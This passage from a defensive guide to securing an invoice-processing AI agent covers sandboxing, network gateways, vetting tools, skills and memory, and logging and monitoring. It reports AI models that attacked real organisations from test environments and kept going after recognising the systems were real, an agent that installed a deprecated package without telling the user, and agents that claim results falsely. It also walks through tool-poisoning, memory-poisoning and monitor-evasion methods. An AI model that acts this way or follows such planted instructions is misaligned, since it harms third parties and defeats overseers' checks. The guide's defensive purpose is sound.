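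2. A program asks the gateway to connect to a named service, such as the supplier database.
3. The gateway compares the name and port with the list and refuses anything that isn't on it.
4. The gateway looks up the service's numerical address itself. If an outside name leads to a machine on the company's internal network, the gateway refuses.
5. The gateway opens the connection and records it.

Name lookups need the same control. When a program looks up `salary-42000.thief.example`, the request normally ends up at the server that answers for `thief.example`, so the thief learns the salary even if the program never opens a connection. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through designated trusted servers. A trusted server that forwards every lookup would still leak the salary, so it should answer only for names on the allowlist.

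The general weakness of an allowlist is that an allowed service may accept uploaded data. Suppose the company allows a cloud storage provider because its backups go there. A thief can open an account with the same provider, and hostile code can upload the price list to that account. The gateway usually can't distinguish this upload from a backup, because an encrypted connection shows it the service but not the account.

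The company can reduce this risk by leaving general-purpose services off the list and keeping its own copy of anything the agent needs to download, such as software packages. Some providers let customers block connections from their networks to accounts they don't own. The gateway can also decrypt the traffic to check the account and the type of request, but then an attacker who breaks into the gateway can read everything that passes through it.

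An agent that can download but not upload can still leak data, because a web address can carry data. Fetching a page whose address ends in `?salary=42000`, for example, sends that figure to the site's server. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers have built systems to stop agents from automatically fetching addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. An address that an attacker made up to carry one company's data is unlikely to be in a public index.

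### Agents that use a browser

Some suppliers don't email their invoices, so customers have to download them from a website. If the company gave its agent a browser for this, it would have to decide whose browser profile the agent uses. A profile stores saved passwords and the cookies that keep a person logged in. With Priya's profile, the agent could open her email and any other site where she is logged in.

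Browsers normally stop one site's code from reading another site's pages. This doesn't constrain the agent, which can read both pages and type text from one into the other. An attacker could hide instructions on a supplier's website for the agent to open Priya's email and copy a message into a form.

The agent should therefore have a separate profile with no saved passwords, inside a sandbox that the harness deletes after the job. Where possible, it should also browse logged out. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers offer a mode in which the agent acts without the user's credentials, which reduces the potential for leaks. Leaks are still possible in this mode, since an agent that already has the price list in its input can type it into a public form.

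Logged-out browsing won't work for a supplier's portal. The company can instead create an account that can only download invoices, and use a new browser session for each supplier so that text on one portal can't lead the agent to use a login at another. The gateway can then limit each session to that portal's addresses. The list of allowed addresses needs care, because many sites load their login page or documents from other domains, and each domain added may also accept data that the agent sends out.

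### Industrial equipment

A wrong action by an agent connected to machinery can injure someone. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with American and foreign partners. The document covers AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It describes industrial networks as layers, from sensors and motors at the bottom to business systems at the top. Language models typically belong in the business layers, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

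Suppose the invoice company has a refrigerated warehouse and wants the agent to check electricity bills against the cooling plant's meter. The agent needs the readings, but it has no reason to reach the plant. The company could arrange this in three parts:

- Segmented networks. The cooling controls sit on their own network, and the agent's environment has no route to it.
- Outward-only data. The plant sends its readings to a store on the business network every hour, and the agent reads the store. CISA recommends this kind of push arrangement, without standing access into the plant, and one-way transfer wherever data crosses to business networks. Special hardware can make the link physically one-way.
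- Separate safety functions. The device that stops a compressor when the pressure gets too high runs on its own controller, and only an engineer at the machine can change its settings.

CISA warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Operators can apply this warning by putting the safety device where the agent cannot access it, so that the device will still stop the compressor if someone hijacks the agent.

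Engineers can't use a one-way link to send a repair or a new setting. The agent can also still affect equipment through people who act on its reports. If it wrongly reports that a compressor is using too much power, an operator may turn the compressor down. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor.

CISA advises limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also wants operators to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. Some new devices come with AI features that may need an internet connection, which could bypass the separation between networks. CISA tells operators to ask vendors whether the product can run on site without continuous internet access, and to agree with them on when the operator can switch the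 AI features off.

### Test environments that were not offline

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models had attacked real organisations from test environments that were supposed to be offline. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude was taking capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the environment, had left the machines connected to the internet without either company knowing.

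Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

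A Meta spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. According to NPR (2026), Meta wouldn't give more details of what the model did. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed person who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems.

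Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google's Heather Adkins said the model thought the websites were part of the test and stopped in all three cases, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. TechCentral.ie also writes that Gemini bypassed the test's safeguards. According to Sabin, however, Irregular said that internet access was unintentionally available. Irregular's explanation is more believable because it matches the other companies' accounts and Irregular had little reason to invent a mistake of its own.

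OpenAI reported the same kind of misconfiguration in Irregular's tests of its models. The total number of incidents is unclear because, according to The Record, Irregular's report didn't give it. None of these models had to escape a sandbox, unlike the OpenAI models that exploited an unknown flaw to escape theirs and then attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic says that validating every path to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The only barrier was a false statement in the prompt, which probably made matters worse because the models had been told that nothing they could reach was real.

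The models' own judgement was an unreliable substitute for isolation. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. A newer Claude model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, though Anthropic cautions that these incidents were not a controlled comparison.

A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. The invoice company could easily have the same problem if it rents the environment where `run_code` runs, because the company and the vendor may each assume that the other is blocking network access.

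### Checking the spreadsheet sandbox

The company can test the isolation by running a program that tries to break the rules from inside. The program should start through `run_code`, as the agent's programs do, and use dummy files instead of real salary data.

| Try this from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Open the current spreadsheet and write a total to the output folder | Both work |
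| Open a dummy payroll file by its full path, by a path containing `..`, and through a link | "Not found" or "permission denied" each time |
| Write to a start-up file, and to the folder that holds the original invoices | "Permission denied" |
| Change the harness's configuration or its list of tools | "Not found" or "permission denied", with no option to approve |
| Connect to a test website the company owns, by name and by numerical address | The connection fails, and the website's log shows no visit |
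| Look up a made-up name under a domain the company controls | No answer, and the domain's server records no question |
| Connect to the supplier database, the payment service and the host machine | Every connection fails |
| Search the environment and files for a dummy password planted on the host | Nothing found |
| Start 1,000 processes, fill the memory, and run an endless loop | The sandbox stops each attempt at its limit, and other jobs carry on normally |
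| Leave a file and a running program behind, then start another job | Neither is there |
| Start a second program that repeats the forbidden attempts | The same refusals |

The first row guards against a misleading pass, since a broken sandbox would also refuse the actions in the other rows. The network tests need a similar precaution because a connection can also fail when the test website is down. Someone should open the same address from an ordinary computer just before and just after each test.

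The file, network and password tests take seconds, so the harness can run them each time it creates a sandbox, before it loads the supplier's spreadsheet. If any forbidden attempt succeeds, the harness should delete the sandbox, hold the invoice and alert the agent's owner. The resource tests should run on a spare machine, because a failed test could take down everything else running on the host.

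## Vetting tools, add-ons and stored memory

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, but much of what shapes an agent's behaviour is text written outside the company. The harness adds some of that text to the model's input when a person installs a tool, and some when the agent recalls notes from earlier jobs. The company needs to vet each tool and stored note before the agent uses it, and again when it changes.

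| Component | What it is | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software package | Someone else's code, usually with more packages beneath it | It runs with the access of the program that includes it |
| MCP server | A separate program that offers tools | Its code runs on the company's machine or the publisher's, and its results enter the model's input |
| Tool description | A short text about what a tool does and which arguments it takes | The harness adds it to the input before the model calls anything |
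| Skill | A folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts | The harness adds the instructions when a task seems to need them |
| Project instruction file | Standing instructions kept with a project | The harness usually loads it at the start of every session |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier jobs | The harness retrieves the notes that look relevant |

Developers often distribute MCP servers and skills through the same public registries as ordinary software, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) points out that the registries' old problems, such as hijacked publisher accounts and malicious uploads, therefore apply directly to these add-ons.

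### Harm without malicious code

Suppose the invoice company installs a skill for handling foreign invoices that includes an instruction to use the bank details on the invoice instead of those on file. The skill contains no program, so a virus scanner would find nothing. The model treats the instruction as guidance, and the agent already has the access to follow it. The security firm Snyk notes that skills inherit all of an agent's permissions. Tool descriptions can redirect an agent in the same way. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* explains that the model doesn't distinguish an accurate description from one that contains an attacker's directions.

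A skill can be dangerous even if its author meant no harm. The security firm Aikido found skills with an instruction to download and run a package called `react-codeshift`, which didn't exist. The instruction had spread to 237 code repositories, mostly by direct copying. Anyone could have registered the name and filled the package with malware. According to *Agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands*, an Aikido researcher registered the name first and then saw one to four downloads a day, apparently from agents following the skills.

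Skills are also hard to investigate afterwards. A log can record a tool call's arguments and result, but for a skill it can record only that the harness loaded the text. The security firm Noma, whose analysis appears in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), says that linking a later action to one of the skill's instructions is guesswork.

### Poisoning, replacement, impersonation and vulnerable code

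Tool poisoning means putting hostile instructions in a tool's description. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because the description is in the model's input whenever it chooses an action. AI Central's *The Model Context Problem* recounts a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a tool looked like a simple calculator to the user, but its description contained instructions for the model to read a private login key and pass it as an argument. A 2025 benchmark called MCPTox tested 20 models with 1,312 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers. The attack success rate reached 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Those models are now old, so the figure doesn't show how often the attack works today.

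A tool can also pass review and become malicious later. In June 2026, the security firm AIR published a harmless skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA passed it, and AIR then changed what was at the address. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's own claim that the skill reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's file and its review on GitHub, and cautions that AIR sells security products. The case qualifies Noma's view that skills resist this kind of replacement because they are usually static files, since AIR changed the linked instructions without changing the skill's file.

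Attackers can disguise malicious tools by giving them familiar names. In January 2026, an attacker published 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace, under names similar to those of popular tools. OwnYourAI's *How to Vet AI Agent Plugins & Skills* reports that the skills were installed more than 9,000 times and that the attacker inflated download counts by 4,000 to make them look trustworthy. An attacker can also take over a name that its owner has abandoned. Ox Security, another security vendor, checked 5,095 MCP server hostnames and found that over 2% no longer led anywhere. Some were for sale, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, so a buyer could pose as the old server.

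A tool from an honest publisher can still be unsafe if its code has flaws. Glow Labs found a serious one in an old MCP server that lets agents control a browser through Puppeteer. An attacker can exploit it through prompt injection to run any command on the machine. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and won't fix the flaw, though nobody has yet seen an attack that uses it. Agents still install such servers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a session in which an agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

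### What Ox Security counted

Ox Security's *Plug and Pray* report covers 542,207 open-source components that the firm analysed between July and October 2026. They came from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine gives these shares of the components that Ox flagged as suspicious:

| Found in flagged components | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
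| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |
| Instructions to send data out | Not given | 44% |

Infosecurity Magazine doesn't explain how Ox chose the components or decided which to flag. Ox sells security products, so it benefits if the threat looks large. The 0% for skills is not very surprising, because a text file normally has no installation step that could run code.

These are shares of flagged components, so they don't mean that 22% of all MCP servers contain hostile instructions. If Ox had flagged 1% of servers, for example, the 22% would amount to 0.22% of all servers. Flagged components can also turn out to be harmless. In a study led by Yi Liu and Zhihao Chen, summarised by the site hackernoobtips, automated scanners flagged 4,287 of 98,380 skills. After observing their behaviour, the researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 3.7% of the flagged skills and 0.16% of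 the total.

Other estimates are much higher. The security firm Straiker classes about 5% of the ClawHub skills it analysed as either openly malicious or doubtful. The gap probably reflects different marketplaces and definitions. *Technical Report* (2026) manually confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, including some that installed malware or stole data.

### A vetting procedure

The invoice company can apply the same steps to every component:

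1. Identify the publisher. A person should follow a link from the publisher's own website, not let the agent supply a package name from memory. Formal proof of identity is rare. According to Island's *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English*, 92% of the packages with an identifiable owner had no sign that the owner was a verified organisation, and such a sign only confirms control of a domain.
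2. Read the code and all the text. That includes descriptions, argument names, set-up instructions and invisible characters. If a skill tells the agent to follow instructions at a web address, copy the approved instructions into the skill and remove the link.
3. Pin the version and the hashes. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string.
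4. Require fresh approval for every change. The harness can store a hash of each tool's name, description and schema, compare it with what the server returns, and switch off any tool that no longer matches.
5. Run a private registry, a company server that holds only approved copies, and block installation from anywhere else. Public marketplaces are a poor substitute for the company's own review. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious test server.
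6. Remove unused tools. A tool that nobody has called for a year still adds its description to the model's input and may contain flaws that nobody will fix.

Automated scanners can help with step 2, but they are too unreliable to be the only check. Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile* (2025) reports that researchers built 120 malicious MCP servers and ran two open-source scanners on them. One detected only four, while the other did better but missed deceptive wording. Scanners also raise false alarms. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) ran an NVIDIA scanner on his firm's 53 skills. It flagged 39 and recommended against installing 15, almost all of them official plugins.

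Comparing hashes is more dependable, but it detects only changes. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) combines it with a search for suspicious wording. The scan caught all 20 poisoned tools in the test set and raised no alarms on 42 genuine ones. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that a tool poisoned before its first approval would become part of the trusted baseline. Ox's figures suggest that poisoning usually happens before approval, since 82% of the MCP servers, apparently counting only flagged ones, were already malicious in the first version the firm observed. Requiring fresh approval when a tool changes therefore can't replace a careful first review.

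Approvals have to be narrow. In another Ox test, a malicious MCP server requested a harmless file from a coding agent, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a type of file that often holds passwords and got it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the setting's documented behaviour.

### Pinning the packages underneath

An MCP server's version number can stay the same while the packages it depends on change. The security firm Corelight pinned a server to one exact release, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of packages. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed, including one that handles encryption. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) attributes the changes to the program that started the server, which ignored the project's lock file, a list of every package with its exact version and hash.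 Whenever the program rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever the public registry then offered.

Corelight then installed five servers once from hashed lock files and started them directly. Each server's packages stayed the same over two weeks and 457 starts.

But frozen code stops receiving security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions a fresh installation would have used. Every night, Corelight's James Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known flaws, and he updates any vulnerable server the next morning. The invoice company could run the same nightly check, but someone should review each update before it reaches the private registry. If a fix is urgent, the company can switch the tool off until someone has read the changes.

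### Servers on the publisher's machines

If an MCP server runs on the publisher's machines, the company can't verify which code handles its requests. The publisher may show clean source code but run different code. It can also change the code without changing any description, so the descriptions' hashes still match. The company can't see who else reads the data it sends, or whether the server gives other customers different answers. Ox found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that their publishers controlled. The article doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all the servers or only the flagged ones.

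The company can still check the description, who owns the server's domain, and any answers it can compare with another source. A contract can require notice of changes and an outside audit, although an audit covers only the period the auditor examined. For most of its protection, the company has to rely on sending the server very little and giving it only the authority the task needs, including in the access tokens it receives. If an answer could cause serious harm and nothing else can confirm it, the company should run the server itself or not use one.

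### Vetting a currency-conversion tool

Suppose a German supplier starts billing in euros, and Priya finds a free MCP server that offers `convert_currency`. (The tool and all the figures are invented.) The publisher is one person with no connection to a bank, and the tool's description contains an instruction for the model to include the full text of the invoice "for accuracy". A converter needs only a currency and a date, so the company should reject the tool whether the publisher is dishonest or just careless.

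A second server takes only the currency and the date as input. The company reads the server's code, installs it from a lock file, stores the approved copy in the private registry, and runs it in a sandbox that can reach only a central bank's published rates. The payment service does the multiplication, so the model can't alter the result.

The rate the tool returns still needs a check. At 0.86 pounds to the euro, a €5,000 invoice costs £4,300. With a false rate of 0.99, the company would pay £4,950, which is under the £5,000 limit, and checking against a purchase order in euros wouldn't catch the error. If the payment service fetches the official rate separately and holds any payment whose rate differs by more than 2%, a false rate can add at most £86 to this invoice without a person seeing it. Since the payment service would then already have the rate it needs, the company could probably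 drop the tool, and it is better to find this out before installing it.

### How outside content gets into memory

An agent that remembers nothing has to work out each supplier's habits again for every invoice. Many harnesses therefore let the agent save notes and retrieve them in later sessions. Memory poisoning plants a false fact or a hostile instruction in those notes. Suppose the invoice agent still uses the old `create_payment`, which accepts an account number, and has a memory:

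1. In March, a thief emails the agent that Northgate Paper has changed banks, gives his own account number, and asks the agent to remember it for future invoices.
2. The model saves a note: "Northgate Paper's account is now..." The job ends, and the email leaves the model's input.
3. In April, Northgate Paper sends a genuine invoice. The harness searches the memory for notes about this supplier and adds the thief's note to the input.
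4. The model treats the note as something the agent has already established and proposes a payment to the thief.

A filter on April's email would find nothing wrong because the hostile text arrived a month earlier. If the memory stores only the note's wording, it also loses the provenance label that marked the source email as untrusted. Planted memories can do more than introduce false facts. Chu cites work showing that they can also redirect the sequence of an agent's actions across tasks.

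Chu's survey also reports MINJA, an experiment presented at a 2025 conference, in which attackers planted memories using only ordinary queries to the agent. A hostile entry got into the memory in 98.2% of attempts, but that rate doesn't measure how often the entry later caused harm. The attack requires an agent that saves what users type, and it can affect other people only if they share the same memory. An employee at the invoice company could plant the note through typed requests, but an outsider would have to use an email or attachment.

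Memory attacks outside research still seem uncommon. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that security researchers, rather than criminals, are behind most examples so far. Oathe's *We audited 1620 AI agent skills* gives some evidence of a related attack, citing a finding by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal that malicious skills write instructions into an agent's standing instruction file, where they remain after the user removes the skill. The evidence on defences is thinner, because Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting from one session to the next.

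### Controlling what the agent remembers

The strongest control is to restrict what the agent can write. The invoice agent could save notes only on a few fixed topics, such as the layout of a supplier's spreadsheet, in fields that ordinary software can check. It shouldn't be able to edit its own instructions or store permissions, approvals or bank details. A stored entry might look like this (the details are illustrative):

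| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Northgate Paper |
| Topic | Unit of prices in spreadsheets |
| Value | Pence |
| Source | Attachment to an email of 3 March, untrusted |
| Written during | Job 1187 |
| Expires | 1 June |
| Reviewed by | Priya, against two paid invoices |

The harness fills in the source, job number and expiry date, because a model that has read hostile text could enter false ones. When the harness retrieves the note, it restores the untrusted label, and the policy engine applies the same rules to the note as to the original attachment. Review lets the agent use this one value for this one purpose, but the attachment remains untrusted.

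Expiry limits how long a false note can do harm, but a supplier that bills monthly could still send three invoices before the note above expires. The harness shouldn't extend a note's expiry date each time it retrieves the note, or the notes that affect the most payments would never expire.

Review is useful only if the reviewer has something to compare the note with. If an attacker changed "pence" to "pounds", the agent would overstate the supplier's prices a hundredfold. Priya could catch the change by checking earlier invoices, but she would probably miss it if she saw only the note. The company should require review for notes that can affect a payment and let trivial ones expire unreviewed.

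When staff delete a poisoned note, they also have to delete everything that came from it. If the agent wrote a summary while the note was in its input, the false fact may survive there in different words. The harness should record which notes it retrieved for each job, so that staff can find and review later notes from those jobs. For rollback, the company needs dated copies of the memory and the instruction files, stored where the agent's login can't change them. Restoring the copy from 2 March removes the thief's note but also every valid note written since then, so staff would have to check those and add them back.

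Under these rules, the agent can't save the account number that the thief sent, because bank details aren't a permitted topic. The company's current `propose_payment` doesn't accept an account number anyway. But if the number were saved and Priya asked which account Northgate Paper uses, the agent might answer from memory, and she might copy the thief's number into a manual payment. The agent should therefore look up the account in the supplier database every time and say when it last changed.

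## Recording and monitoring what the agent does

Staff can trace a poisoned note to the payments it affected only if the harness recorded which jobs used the note. An ordinary application log won't help much, because it might record a call to the payment service at 10:42 but not the email the agent had just read. A log for an agent has to link each action to the person and task it was carried out for and the text that influenced it.

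### A useful log record

This record covers one payment by the invoice agent (all details are illustrative):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Call number | 88213 |
| Time | 6 October 2026: proposed 10:42:07, approved 11:15:30, paid 16:00:04 |
| User | Priya, from her signed-in session |
| Agent | Invoice agent, daytime identity; harness 3.4; exact model version; instructions 12 |
| Task | Job 1412, process invoice NP-2291 |
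| Sources read | Email and attachment (untrusted), supplier record 118, purchase order 6034, stored note 57 |
| Tool call | `propose_payment`, invoice NP-2291, amount £7,500.00 |
| Policy verdict | Held under policy 17: amount over £5,000 |
| Approver | The accounts manager, from her own signed-in session |
| Result | Paid to the account on file, with the bank's reference |

The log service never edits an entry, so it stores the proposal, the approval and the payment as separate entries with the same call number. The table combines these entries.

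If the agent starts misreading prices on a Tuesday, staff can use the version numbers to check whether someone changed the model, the instructions or the policy on Monday. The list of sources lets them trace a hostile email to every job in which the agent read it. Refused calls need to be logged in the same detail as successful ones, because a refused payment may be the first sign that someone is sending the company hostile invoices. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend logging changes to identities and privileges. A payment that complied with the policy may still be worth checking if someone raised the limit an hour earlier.

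The agencies warn that agent logs can become very large and repetitive. Much of the repetition occurs because the input to each step includes the text from earlier steps. If each of 20 steps adds the same amount of text, storing the full input every time takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 units of space instead of 20. To avoid this, the log service can store each piece of text once and refer to it by its hash.

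### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence of what it did, whether it is following hostile instructions in text it has read or just freeing disk space. The agencies therefore recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it.

For the invoice agent, the harness and the payment service can send their entries to a separate log service. Their credentials should allow them to add entries but not to change or delete any. The model has no tool for accessing the log, and the `run_code` sandbox has no network route to the log service.

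A chain of hashes makes later tampering visible. For each record $r_n$, the log service computes

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $h_{n-1}$ is the previous record's hash. If someone alters record 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A person who controls the log service could recompute the whole chain, so the company should copy the latest hash every hour to a system with different administrators. The chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the harness wrote it.

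Log entries should also have fixed fields. In a plain text log, an attacker could fake a manager's approval by putting a line break in an invoice, followed by text that looks like an approval entry.

### Checking the agent's account against other records

When an agent writes "Paid £4,200 to Northgate Paper", the statement may be false. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) points out a basic limit of checking only what the agent produced. If the agent invents a result without calling a tool, there is no tool output to compare it with.

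The bank's record is better evidence because the model can't write to it. The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. The company could compare the agent's messages, the harness's log and the bank's list of transfers every hour:

| Mismatch | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agent reports a payment, but the harness recorded no call | The model invented it |
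| The harness recorded one failure and one success, but the bank lists two transfers | The agent retried after a late confirmation |
| The bank lists a transfer that the harness didn't record | Someone paid by hand, or a thief has the credential |
| The harness recorded a success, but the bank lists no transfer | The bank rejected the payment later |

The second row is the double payment to Northgate Paper, which looks like a normal retry in the harness's log. The bank's record contains nothing about the email or the task. The company needs both records, with a shared payment reference to connect them. If an outside firm runs the receiving system, the company should arrange access to that firm's logs in advance.

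### Secrets and personal data

A log that contains every invoice, password and salary the agent encountered is an attractive target for attackers. Passwords and tokens shouldn't be in it. The credential broker already keeps them out of the model's input, and the harness can record a token's identifier instead of the token. A scanner that looks for strings formatted like keys can catch some that get logged anyway.

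Personal data is harder to leave out of the log, because an investigator may need the exact text that misled the model. The company can keep record numbers, hashes and the last four digits of account numbers in the main log, and the full text in a second store that only investigators can open. Hashing a full account number protects it poorly, because an attacker can hash every possible 14-digit number and look for a match.

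The company should delete the full text sooner than the main log, but keep it long enough to investigate attacks that take effect late. The thief's note about Northgate Paper had no effect for a month, so a 14-day limit would have erased the email before anyone had a reason to look for it. Keeping the text for six months would be safer but less private. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that preserves users' privacy as an open research problem.

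### Rules, baselines and sequences

The simplest detectors are fixed rules, such as an alert for three refused payments in an hour, a new tool on the agent's list, or a connection blocked by the gateway. Analysts can understand these alerts quickly, but rules miss anything nobody anticipated, and broad rules raise many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites work in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs.

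Rules that verify a fact can do much better. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) evaluated several monitors on 2,823 agent runs. One check used the tool results an agent received to recompute the total it reported. This caught 60% of failed runs, with no false alarms on 63 healthy ones. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised detection to 96%.

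Another check compares each tool result with the formats the tool can return. It detected 46% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted a result, and 215 of the 218 detections came within one step of the corruption. It raised no false alarms on 1,825 healthy runs. For the invoice agent, this check would flag a supplier lookup that returned an error page, but not a false account number in the right format. Dubey mostly tested malfunctions in small models, so the results are weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

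A baseline monitor learns what normal runs look like and flags departures from them. It can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an agent that suddenly makes 60 calls per invoice. Dubey's version caught 54% of failures and falsely flagged 17% of healthy runs. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it flagged 75% of healthy runs. The invoice company would therefore need a new baseline whenever it changed models.

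Detectors trained on examples of attacks have a similar weakness. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, hid tool names from one such detector so that every tool would look new. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Attackers can also exploit what a detector has learned. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected text reduced another detector's catch rate from 77.1% to 3.3%, although the researchers didn't test whether the longer text would still mislead an agent.

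Some actions are suspicious only in combination. A thief with access to the supplier portal could change a supplier's contact address in June and its bank details in July, so that the company's warning about the new account goes to him. Each change looks routine, so the company needs a rule that flags any supplier whose address and bank details both change within, say, 90 days. A thief can evade the rule by waiting longer, but a longer window would flag more honest suppliers that have moved office and changed banks. The rule also depends on each supplier having the same number in every system's records.

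### Decoys

A decoy is a file, credential or record that no legitimate task should touch. The invoice company could put a dummy `salaries_backup.xlsx` on the shared drive, a fake supplier in the database, and an access token that doesn't work in a settings file. Any attempt to use one triggers an alert.

Decoys produce few false alarms if the company places them well, and they need no model of normal behaviour. They also catch an agent that strays when no attacker is involved. A decoy token might have exposed the PocketOS agent's search for a credential, but only if the agent had tried the decoy before the real one.

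Backup programs and search indexers open every file, so the company has to exclude those programs from the alert. The agent's instructions and stored notes shouldn't mention the decoys, since hostile text could get the agent to reveal them. The main weakness of decoys is that many attacks involve only the tools and records the agent normally uses. For example, an agent tricked into overpaying an invoice uses the same tools and records as it would to pay the correct amount.

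### Models that review actions

A second model can check whether the agent's actions serve the user's request. Abbasi and colleagues tested a released prompt for this purpose, AlignmentCheck, with two models on recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, scoring each run after it had finished. The reviewing model received the request, the tool names and the arguments, but not the tool results, which contained the injected text.

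| Monitor | What it had to find | Detected | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | Hijacked runs | 90.0% | 17.3% | After the run |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Hijacked runs | 88.3% | 3.8% | After the run |
| Dubey's model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Failed runs | 54.8% | 5.2% | Not given |
| Dubey's baseline monitor | Failed runs | 54% | 17% | Varies with the failure |
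| Dubey's check of tool results | Corrupted results | 46% | 0 of 1,825 runs | Nearly always within one step |

Dubey's judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted content. The baseline monitor caught all the cases with corrupted content in that comparison, so the two cover different failures.

Model judges are also bad at catching agents that wrongly claim success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a detector based on the structure of the run found 72% of these cases when it could flag one run in ten, while the strongest model judge found 13%. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms.

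When attacks are rare, most alerts can be false even at the false-alarm rates in the table, as with input classifiers. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that if 2% of runs were hijacked, only 9.6% of Llama's alerts and 32.0% of Sonnet 5.5's would be correct. Two percent is already a high rate of successful attacks for most companies. On a second, synthetic benchmark, which included harmless runs designed to look suspicious, Sonnet 5.5 wrongly flagged 31.3% of the runs without a successful attack. A company should therefore measure false alarms on its own agent's runs before relying on a reviewing model.

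### The alert load

Take a large company whose agents make 50,000 tool calls a day (an illustrative figure). A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them produces

$$50{,}000 \times 0.001 = 50 \text{ false alerts a day}$$

At ten minutes each, they take 8 hours and 20 minutes, so one analyst would spend a full workday on them and have no time left to investigate a real attack.

The reviewing models would require more people. If an average run has 20 calls, 50,000 calls make 2,500 runs. At Sonnet's false alarm rate of 3.8%, about 95 harmless runs would raise an alert, creating 16 hours of work. At Llama's rate of 17.3%, about 430 harmless runs would raise an alert, creating 72 hours of work, enough for nine analysts. The company can reduce this work by grouping alerts from the same job and sending only the riskiest jobs to the reviewing model.

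The invoice company has a much smaller problem with false alerts. It processes 300 invoices a month at 20 calls each, or 6,000 calls, so a 0.1% false-alert rate means six false alerts and one hour of work a month. Its difficulty is that an alert raised after 6 p.m. on Friday may go unread until Monday morning.

### What to block and what to review afterwards

An alert prevents harm only if someone can act on it in time:

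$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{review}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{final}}$$

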